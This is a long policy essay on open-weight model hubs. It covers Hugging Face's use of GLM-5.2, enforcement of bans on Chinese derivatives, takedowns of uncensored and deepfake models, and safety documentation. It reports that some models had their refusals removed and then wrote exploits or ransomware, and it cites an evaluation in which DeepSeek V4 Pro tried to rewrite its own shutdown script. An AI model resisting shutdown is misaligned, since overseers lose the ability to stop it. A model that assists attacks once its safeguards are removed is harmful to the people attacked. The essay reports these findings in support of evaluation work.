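In July 2026, after the break-in, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face identified the model as zai-org/GLM-5.2, which is the repository of Z.ai, the name Zhipu AI uses abroad.

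According to a later account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company had actually used nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, a quantised copy in Nvidia's repository. Delangue also credited Nvidia in an August interview, saying "We used the American version of a Chinese model" and adding that Nvidia had made the model better (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

Chinese state radio described it differently. In its report, reproduced in Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026), Delangue calls it a derivative version that Nvidia redistributed. The report also credits a Chinese model with helping to stop the attack, while Hugging Face's own disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with analysing the log.

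The first disclosure was probably shorthand, since people often name the original model when they mean a compressed copy. But the two repositories contain different weights, and a content hash in the disclosure would have shown which were meant. The company that runs the largest hub published two names for one model within weeks, so ordinary users will do the same.

Nvidia seems to have changed the model's format more than its abilities. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the original has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or two bytes per weight. At 4 bits per weight it would need about 377 gigabytes, plus some overhead. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* is labelled as quantised and 4-bit, with no label for further training. Quantisation by itself adds no abilities and often makes a model slightly less accurate, so Delangue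 may have meant that the copy is cheaper to run. Nvidia also offers GLM-5.2 as an online service. In the model card for that service, NVIDIA (2026) credits Z.ai and describes the model as "not owned or developed by NVIDIA".

The model is Chinese by descent because Z.ai trained it, and any bias or hidden flaw in the weights could well survive the rounding. But an American company published the copy, another American company ran it, and none of the data went to Z.ai. There would be no reason for a law meant to keep data from reaching Beijing to cover Nvidia's copy, but there would be for a law about hidden flaws. Delangue's phrase is a fair description, but it doesn't settle which law should apply.

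American law already has to deal with such cases. The part of the defence act that restricts DeepSeek, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, defines the AI it covers by developer. It names DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and High Flyer's associates, and also covers AI from companies on certain lists or under foreign influence. The law firm Freshfields warns that applying the full definition requires checking an AI's origins and ownership.

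Nvidia published the quantised copy, so a contractor who checks only the publisher will miss the original developer, Z.ai. Z.ai is on the US Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon*.

### Could anyone enforce a ban on derivatives?

The answer depends on what the law counts as a derivative, which Congress would have to settle in a text such as Section 1651. Present methods cope well with exact copies and badly with models trained on another model's answers:

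| Method | Exact copy | Quantised or fine-tuned version | New model trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Matches | Doesn't match | Doesn't match |
| Developer's signature | Remains valid | Fails | Fails |
| Base-model entry | Depends on the uploader | Depends on the uploader | Depends on the uploader |
| Test of the weights | Shows a relationship | Usually shows a relationship | Treats the model as unrelated |
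| Test of the answers | Shows a relationship | Usually shows a relationship | Unreliable |

A hub could use hashes to find unaltered copies of a banned model and the family tree to find its declared derivatives. However, a ban would give uploaders a strong reason to leave the base-model entry blank or name a permitted model, so the family tree would become less accurate as soon as the law began to rely on it.

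The hub would then need to test whether models descend from a banned one, and even a low false positive rate becomes a problem when few of them do. For example, a test might detect 85 percent of real derivatives and wrongly flag 2 percent of unrelated models. If 2,000 of 10,000 models descend from a banned one, the test flags 1,700 of them and 160 unrelated models, so about 91 percent of the flagged models are derivatives. If only 200 do, it flags 170 of them and 196 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models are unrelated.

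Comparing weights should work better, because related models usually give results far beyond any reasonable threshold. A hub already has the files it would need to check, and it could easily obtain banned open-weight models for comparison. Checking 3 million repositories against 500 Chinese base models would take 1.5 billion comparisons, although the hub could rule out many by looking at the models' designs. With a threshold of 0.001, that many comparisons could produce 1.5 million false alarms, so the threshold would have to be much stricter.

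A developer can merge weights from several parent models, some Chinese and some not. Zhu and colleagues' second test can identify which layers came from which parent, but legislators would have to decide how many layers must come from Chinese models for the merged model to count as Chinese.

Copying is hardest to detect when someone trains a new model on another model's answers. If the answers came from a closed American service, the company that runs it may have a log of the requests, but Alibaba has no log if someone generated them by running Qwen on a private computer. The new model may show some of Qwen's traits, but it could also have learned them from Qwen's writing that other people posted online.

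A ban would also be easier to enforce against large companies than against individuals. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that individuals could use a VPN to get around a block on DeepSeek's website or app, although restrictions on payments and app stores would still have an effect. Large companies that use Chinese models are more visible. For example, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, runs GLM-5.2 and Kimi in its products, and its chief executive says they have cut its AI spending by nearly half.

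Companies like this could comply if they kept good records. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises them to list every base model and fine-tune they use, with its source, version, licence and file hashes. The government could require suppliers to certify this information and punish those who lie, much as customs authorities do with the origin of goods. The government would have little other evidence of origin for a model trained on another model's answers, because often only the developer knows what was in the training data.

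## Can a dangerous model be removed when copies sit on several hubs?

A model with copies on four hubs stays publicly available until all four remove it, and the largest hub often leaves up material that breaks its own rules.

### How Hugging Face removes a model

Hugging Face's content policy lists kinds of "restricted content" that are "subject to immediate action". ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the bans on content designed to damage or break into computer systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* (2026). Its companion page, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, quotes the bans on sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors.

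One of the rules came from Australia, where the online safety regulator, eSafety, warned Hugging Face that Australians had used models from the site to make sexual images of real children. The company then changed its terms for every account holder. Before uploading a model, users must now take steps to reduce the risk that people will use it to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face fails to enforce the new terms, the regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

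According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a repository from its page, which opens a public discussion there. This works well for a broken file or a licence dispute, but much less well for a woman who has found a model that imitates her, because the report draws attention to the model. She can email the company's safety team instead.

An older Hugging Face statement says that, without removing a risky model, the company may show it less prominently, ask the uploader to make it private, or gate it so that users must request access. Gating works well when a laboratory wants to know who has its weights. It offers little protection when the uploader wants people to use the model for harm, because the uploader usually sets the conditions and approves the requests.

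When Hugging Face removes a model, it deletes the repository or disables access to it, and it can also suspend the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court settlement body, according to ConductAtlas.

Removing a model from a hub leaves its derivatives online because each has its own repository. If Hugging Face removed IBM's Granite 3.1, its 146 declared descendants would remain until somebody reviewed them. In 2024 the American company Runway deleted its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very popular image model. Programs that requested the model by its old name stopped working, but the derivatives stayed online and another account soon re-uploaded the weights.

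Removing a model from a hub also doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and these can accumulate quickly. On 7 May 2026, somebody uploaded a fake version of an OpenAI model that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It had over 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to Hive Security (2026). Automated downloads can inflate such a count, so the number of victims may be far lower.

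### Thousands of uncensored models and one removal

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their refusals, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2 percent of the site's repositories. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) covers only the most common type of uncensored model and reports over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Both counts rely on uploaders' labels, so they miss unlabeled uncensored models.

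In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another uncensored GLM-5.3 to users who accepted its conditions, and that other accounts were marketing models for cyberattacks. One uploader claimed to have tested a model by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

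A possible reason is that the policy bans content "designed" for break-ins. A model without refusals will write malicious code on request, but it will also answer a novelist's questions about poison or help a company test its own defences. GitHub handles the same problem by judging a tool in context, including how its developer markets it and which sites it links to. If Hugging Face uses a similar test, an uploader can pass it by giving the same weights a more neutral name. But such a test would still have caught several of the models Stokel-Walker found, so it can't explain why those stayed up.

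Michigan Public reports some legitimate uses for uncensored models. Security researchers work with them, and police could use one to simulate how terrorists might plan an attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool that removes refusals, objects to a few companies deciding which questions a model may answer. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, since people run these models on their own computers. For example, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research a bombing.

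The danger also depends on what the original model can do. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions.

Taking down an uncensored version leaves the original model available, and free tools let people with little expertise make another uncensored version from it. Hugging Face could cut off its supply of the original only by removing GLM-5.3 itself, which would also take it away from people who use it lawfully.

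### The rules on Chinese hubs

The Chinese hub OpenCSG has stricter rules than Hugging Face in most respects. Its *User Agreement* forbids "reactionary", pornographic and violent content, and lets OpenCSG delete anything that the hub or the authorised regulator believes is illegal.

| | Hugging Face | OpenCSG |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Optional for most downloads | Required; some functions need proof of identity |
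| Sexual content | Banned if it involves minors, harassment or a lack of consent | All pornography banned |
| Hacking | Bans content designed for break-ins or for generating malicious code | Bans users from breaking into systems or spreading viruses |
| Sanctions | Removal, suspension or closure of the account | The same, and the hub may announce the penalty publicly |

Chinese law explains much of this. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a site that finds prohibited content posted by its users must stop it spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, images and sound, require services to review what users enter and what the service generates. ModelScope operates under the same laws.

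These laws mainly cover what people publish, and a file of weights is harder to classify. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that China's main rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China, whether or not the weights are open. A company that turned an uncensored model into a public chatbot would almost certainly break them, because the model would answer political questions that the rules require it to refuse. Storing the same weights for download is less clearly a breach. OpenCSG's agreement makes uploaders responsible for following the law and disclaims liability for the models they upload.

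The Chinese government has more power over a Chinese hub than the American government has over Hugging Face, but dangerous models may not be removed faster in China. No public count of removals appears to exist for OpenCSG or ModelScope.

Hubs can reach different decisions about the same model because of rules on politics. In 2023, when Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing, one of its co-founders justified the decision partly by a ban on impersonation without consent, according to 404 Media. A Chinese hub would have had to remove the model even if it allowed impersonation. If Chinese officials asked foreign hubs to delete such a model along with one built for ransomware, the hubs would have good reason to treat the two requests differently.

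### The models that Civitai deleted

The best-documented case of models moving between hubs began in May 2025, when Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. People had used many of these models to make nonconsensual sexual images of women.

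*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models, and users organised an archive on the chat service Discord. They downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, some using software that moved them in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) found that the copies had names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up. The archivists ran a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new address.

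Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had collected data on more than 230,000 Civitai models for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). They gave 404 Media a list of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted, with the content hash of each. The reporter entered items from the list into the archivists' website and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

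About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. The true share could be higher, and other copies may have gone to sites that nobody checked. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to search for exact copies itself.

Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media's requests for comment. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the models were still up more than a week later. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed, including one for sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. The company removed only some of them and did not ban the most active uploaders.

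Different rules may explain some of this delay. Civitai had banned all models of real people, while Hugging Face bans sexual content without consent. The list included two models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might use for satire. But Transformer also sent models whose file names or descriptions made their sexual purpose explicit, and Hugging Face still left some of those up.

A year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, as was some or all of the material from the accounts it had identified. But most of those accounts still existed, and Hugging Face hosted many similar tools. One user offered more than a dozen tools for making nude images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress.

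The law had put little pressure on hubs to remove the tools. Sharing sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in the United States and Britain, but as of June neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing tools for making them, though Britain had passed one. In the European Union, a ban on AI systems that make these images was due to apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics.

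### The chance that one copy survives

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of hubs matters. The probabilities here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a dangerous model has a copy on each of four hubs, and each hub removes its copy with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all four copies disappear is 0.9 multiplied by itself four times, or about 66 percent. The chance that at least one survives is therefore:

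1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

With a single hub, the chance that a copy survives would be 10 percent. To match that with four hubs, each would have to remove its copy about 97.4 percent of the time. If one of the four ignores every removal request, a copy will always survive, however careful the other three are.

Real hubs don't decide independently, because a news report can alert all of them at once. Suppose five in every six dangerous models attract publicity, and each hub removes those with probability 0.98 and the obscure ones with probability 0.5. Each hub's average removal probability is still 0.9, but the chance that a copy survives somewhere falls to about 22 percent because the hubs' failures are concentrated on the same obscure models.

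The hubs can also miss different models. One hub may tolerate political impersonation and another may tolerate hacking tools, so one often keeps a model that another removes. If four hubs each remove 90 percent of dangerous models, the chance that a copy survives must lie between 10 percent, if they all miss the same models, and 40 percent, if no two miss the same model.

That range is fairly narrow, so how often each hub removes dangerous models matters more than how closely the hubs' decisions match. If each hub independently removed half of the dangerous models, at least one copy would survive 94 percent of the time. Hugging Face's response to Transformer in 2025 gives no reason to assume a removal rate as high as 0.9, even for models reported directly.

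The calculation uses a fixed number of copies, but Civitai's ban prompted people to make new ones. If a hub announces a takedown in advance, people have time to do this. Mirrors that fetch files from Hugging Face on request make removal easier, because they lose a model when Hugging Face deletes it, except for any cached copy.

Removing a model from hubs does not delete private copies. According to Michigan Public, Weidmann is working to keep his tool available if hubs start removing uncensored models. Other developers are building networks that have no hub to receive removal requests. AI-Radar describes Noema Atlas, which transfers weights directly between users' computers, as a response to the possibility of a government restricting certain models, such as Chinese ones.

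### Does takedown still help if a copy survives?

A dangerous model can be removed even when copies sit on several hubs, because people who want it have to find it first. The evidence for this is indirect, since no published study appears to have tracked downloads of the same models before and after a takedown.

Civitai's case suggests removal made the models harder to get. Despite an organised campaign, the reporter could find only about a tenth of them on Hugging Face. Those copies had lost their searchable names and sample images, so a casual visitor needed to know about the archivists' website to find them. Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, came back under a recognisable name because nobody had a reason to hide it.

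Takedown works better on tools that people use in a browser. If Hugging Face removes one of its Spaces, visitors lose the tool immediately because they never had the weights. Many visitors seem to want tools that the policy forbids. When AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces without advertising them for sexual use, 73 percent of the requests were sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. AI Forensics also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs of output checking in only 3 percent.

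Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue about these findings on 30 July 2026. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she asked how many such tools the company had removed and how a victim could report one. She also cited a statement by Hugging Face that it would not be technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

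A week later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce nude images of a person, and used it to automatically find such Spaces on Hugging Face. This doesn't refute Hugging Face's statement, because testing an application in advance is different from checking every request. But the company could use such tests to decide which Spaces to remove without reading anyone's prompts.

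The value of takedown therefore depends on how many people have to misuse a model before it does serious damage. The harm from deepfake tools grows with the number of users, and most of them probably won't search long for a hidden copy, so making the tools less convenient to get should prevent much of that harm. But if a model could help one skilled group shut down a power grid, a single surviving copy might be enough, and that group would be willing to search for it.

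A takedown would mostly stop less capable criminals, who also gain most from a model that writes the code for them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he still saw a difference between that and offering models without safeguards to everybody.

### Can a block contain a model within one country?

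A national block does little to keep out a downloadable model. China's filter can't block a single dangerous model on Hugging Face, and its block on the whole site leaves HF-Mirror available to anyone who knows the model's name. But when Hugging Face deletes a model, the mirror can no longer fetch it. A takedown by Hugging Face may therefore restrict access to a dangerous model in China more than the government's block does.

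China could do more by ordering the domestic services ModelScope and OpenCSG to delete every copy and shut down the mirrors. Users would then need VPNs, private copies or direct transfers, and most casual users would probably give up. The government would have to keep looking for re-uploads, however, and it has so far tolerated the mirrors.

A model that originates inside the country is even harder to contain. China's firewall doesn't prevent foreigners from downloading models from ModelScope, and a 4-gigabyte language model fits on a cheap memory stick. Very large models are easier to contain for a while, because few people can run them or afford to distribute them, but even a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2, at about 377 gigabytes, fits on a portable drive.

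A government that blocks a hub also loses some of its influence over that hub, because it has less to threaten the company with and the company has fewer users there to lose. Australia got Hugging Face to change its terms for all users because the company still served Australians and faced a fine if it ignored the regulator.

Online tools are a better target for national action. A British company withdrew three of the most widely used "nudify" services from Australia after an official warning from eSafety. The services had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, and some had featured in cases involving schoolchildren. The regulator expects fewer children to become victims but has published no measurement of the effect, and users could use a VPN or switch to a rival service.

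In those school cases, the user and the victim were in the same country, but cyberattacks can cross borders. Someone can download an uncensored model in one country and use it to attack a hospital in another, and a block in the hospital's country would not stop them.

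## Does safety documentation spread between separated hubs?

A model card can move between hubs with the weights, but a hub also shapes developers' idea of what a normal card looks like, and so what they write in their own. A block could weaken that influence on developers in the blocking country.

### How a hub spreads a habit without a law

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards that would show, among other things, how well a model worked for different groups of people. No law required this, but the format became a common convention on Hugging Face, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on the site. Mitchell joined Hugging Face in 2021.

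Hugging Face encourages uploaders to write a model card but doesn't require one, and about a third of its models have none. Its template has headings for out-of-scope uses and for bias, risks and limitations, so uploaders who have never thought about misuse at least see the topic. Uploaders pick a licence from a menu. Benchmark scores entered in a standard format appear on the model's page, which gives laboratories a reason to report them. Newcomers also copy what they see on popular pages.

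Hugging Face's Transformers library can write a model card automatically when training ends. The card has a heading for intended uses and limitations, followed by the words "More information needed". Many uploaders never edit these defaults, so the heading can spread to a great many pages with only that placeholder under it.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,900 models on Hugging Face. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The study found a licence for 73 percent of the models and training datasets for 39 percent, but technical limitations for only 17 percent and a safety-risk assessment for just under 10 percent. Being able to pick a licence from a menu probably makes people more likely to list one. But testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks, while choosing a licence takes seconds,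 so a better documentation form would close only part of the gap.

The true share of models with some safety information is probably higher than 10 percent, because the study's software seems to miss information that developers write as ordinary text. It recorded no intended use for any of the models, although many model cards describe one.

### How many cards mention safety?

In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues studied about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. If the new cards caused the rise, developers who want more downloads have a reason to write good ones.

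*Learning From the Best* summarises another study, which rated model cards from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most downloaded models had better cards than the 1,000 least downloaded. This could be because good cards attract users, or just because large companies have both popular models and staff to document them.

Later counts differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Pepe and colleagues examined 159,000 models and found information about bias for 18 percent, according to *When Models Meet Users* (2026). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covered only the 500 models with the most downloads on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 of the 500 (75.2 percent) had a card with at least one safety-related keyword.

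Checking a card for one keyword is a lenient test. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined how much detail 100 cards gave. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Many mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations, but few described them in any depth. Cards are often too short to do so, with a median length of about 238 words on Hugging Face, according to Laufer and colleagues.

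So a Chinese developer who copies the usual practice on Hugging Face will write a good technical description but only a sentence or two about safety. Contact with the hub therefore spreads the habit of writing little about safety as well as the habit of describing models well.

### The same model on two hubs

ModelScope and Hugging Face both keep a model's card in a README file that starts with a block of metadata, so a laboratory can upload nearly the same file to both. Many of Alibaba's early models on ModelScope have cards in Chinese with headings for the scope of use, training data, evaluation, and "limitations and possible bias". These are close to the headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, so the convention had reached China's main hub in the hub's first years.

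ModelScope doesn't insist on a full card either. If the uploader writes nothing, the page shows a stock sentence saying the contributor has not provided a detailed introduction. The hubs have differed more on licences. Versions of ModelScope's Python library from 2025 set the licence to Apache 2.0 unless the uploader chose another, whereas Hugging Face lets people leave it blank. A licence on ModelScope is therefore weaker evidence than one on Hugging Face that the developer thought about the terms.

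No published study appears to compare the cards for the same models on the two hubs. Three Chinese models from 2026 show how checking only whether the text matches could give misleading results.

Translating documentation isn't enough to make it usable on the other side of a block. DeepSeek's card for V4, as copied in oproai's *DeepSeek V4*, links to downloads on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. DeepSeek also publishes a separate document on its own website, in English and Chinese, with sections on licensing, use and data. Both versions refer readers to the card on Hugging Face for the hardware and software requirements, and the Chinese version also links to the licence there. A developer in Shanghai who follows the Chinese instructions will therefore end up at a site that China blocks, even though ModelScope has the model.

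Z.ai published little safety information about GLM-5.2 that could spread between hubs. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared its own test results with those Z.ai had published. Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for hacking ability, resistance to attacks on agents or safeguards against misuse, so even a complete copy of its documentation on ModelScope would lack them.

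Important information about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came from outside the company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-run company. Downloaders would still want to know about the result, but it is on an American government website, so somebody has to add it to each hub separately.

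A host can also write its own documentation. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), in the company's catalogue, describes DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro using NVIDIA's template, with fields for the terms of use, the use case and the countries where people may deploy it. It links to DeepSeek's card for the developer's own account. Unlike a copy, a link stays current when DeepSeek edits the card, but it fails if the reader can't reach the site.

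### What Chinese and Western developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, compares AI companies on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, testing and effects after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average score was 41 out of 100, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26.

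Both Chinese companies scored poorly, but Meta also scored poorly, with 31, and no state blocks its developers from Hugging Face. IBM, which also publishes open weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. The gap between IBM and Meta is far larger than the gap between Meta and either Chinese company. The two lowest scores, 14 each, went to the American companies xAI and Midjourney.

The index's method may have been a little unfair to the Chinese companies. For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), IBM and Meta submitted their own reports, while the researchers compiled those on DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company is more likely than an outsider to know where it has published something. The index also scored one flagship model per company, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which are both now old.

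The laboratories' technical papers also vary in how they cover safety. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four Chinese model families in December 2025. Moonshot's paper on Kimi K2, published two and a half weeks after the model, had a section on safety evaluations. For Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, they list papers with detailed benchmark results but mention no safety section. DeepSeek published a 12-page safety report on R1 with a later, peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, about eight months after the model's release. Although the hub's template had not prompted DeepSeek to add details about safety, the journal's news pages reported that it did so in response to reviewers' comments.

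Outside evaluators have filled some of the remaining gaps. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, examined the August version of V4 Pro for DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed the fee in advance. The table gives one finding from each of five evaluations.

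| Evaluator | Model | Published | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | September 2025 | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Never refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits |
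| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | November 2026 | Tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in some tests |

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse.

CAISI has a political assignment. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented its DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese models, such as its finding that none of the 31 public attacks it tried could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2. Its joint work with Britain on K3 also makes the findings harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

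To compare safeguards, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the closed American models through their companies' services, with the companies' filters on. The comparison reflects what users of each model get, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the filters, which an open-weight model loses when somebody downloads it.

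That loss can be large. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports Concordia's finding that V4 Pro tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them. A model card that gave only the 12 percent figure would mislead people who download the weights.

The laboratories' own capability scores also need checking. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as American models from eight months earlier, while on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its set of tests beforehand and included some that were not public. It evaluated capability and cost but not safeguards, so even a model that CAISI has examined may lack an official safety result.

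### What European and Chinese law require

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, including foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, which are the most similar to writing a model card.

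A model with "systemic risk" loses that exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models individually. The developer must then test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

This threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft export rules, but an efficient model can stay below it. By the estimate given earlier, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. A model that uses the same 37 billion weights per token would reach the threshold only after training on

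10^25 / (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 45 trillion tokens

or about three times as much text as V3. A very capable open model could therefore owe Europe a copyright policy and a data summary but no safety tests.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require online services to mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden metadata, but they don't require model cards. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities updated the same month, covers dangers such as weapons misuse and loss of human control, but it is guidance with no penalties.

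The more demanding Chinese requirements apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. A national standard for these services lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial offences and violations of people's rights. Companies must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. They submit the assessment to the regulator.

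The public sees very little of this. According to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the registry had grown to 3,739 tools by April 2025, and the authorities shared approvals mainly through periodic lists. A Chinese laboratory may therefore have extensive test results that do not appear on any hub.

### DeepSeek's European-looking paperwork

DeepSeek's document on V4 has headings for acceptable use, intended use, technical means of integration, required hardware and required software. Almost the same headings appear in a documentation form that the European Commission published in July 2025 along with a code of practice for the AI Act. DeepSeek probably wrote the document with that form in mind.

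On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek also published a policy on "systemic risk", the Act's term. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The European code names nearly the same four but adds radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek may instead have taken them from a Chinese source, since ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek could have used either source without access to a model hub.

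According to Zhao (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek will ask for each area what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. When it plans to release a model openly, it will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. Future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish the model.

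A DeepSeek card that answered all three questions would provide more safety information than nearly any card on Hugging Face. But DeepSeek hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models, so a card could give the conclusion without the evidence. The policy's requirement also covers only DeepSeek's own releases. Somebody who fine-tunes the model can drop the statement, and should if the fine-tuning has made it untrue.

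Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep their self-written safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. The first test will be the model card for DeepSeek's next major release.

### Why do so many cards omit safety tests?

The block is a poor explanation for how little the large Chinese laboratories disclose about safety. They publish on Hugging Face, know its conventions and can read American and European model cards there. ModelScope's early cards already had a heading for limitations, and Meta, which faces no block, discloses about as little as DeepSeek. The block could matter more for developers who use only ModelScope, because they have less contact with foreign practice.

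Researchers could test whether the block slowed the spread of safety documentation by comparing model cards that Chinese developers wrote before and after September 2023 with cards that developers elsewhere wrote over the same period. If it did, the Chinese cards should have fallen behind after that date, especially those written by individuals without a VPN. A simpler test would be to track the next change to Hugging Face's template. If a new safety heading appears in cards from Berlin within a month but takes a year to appear in cards that exist only on ModelScope, separation is a likely cause.

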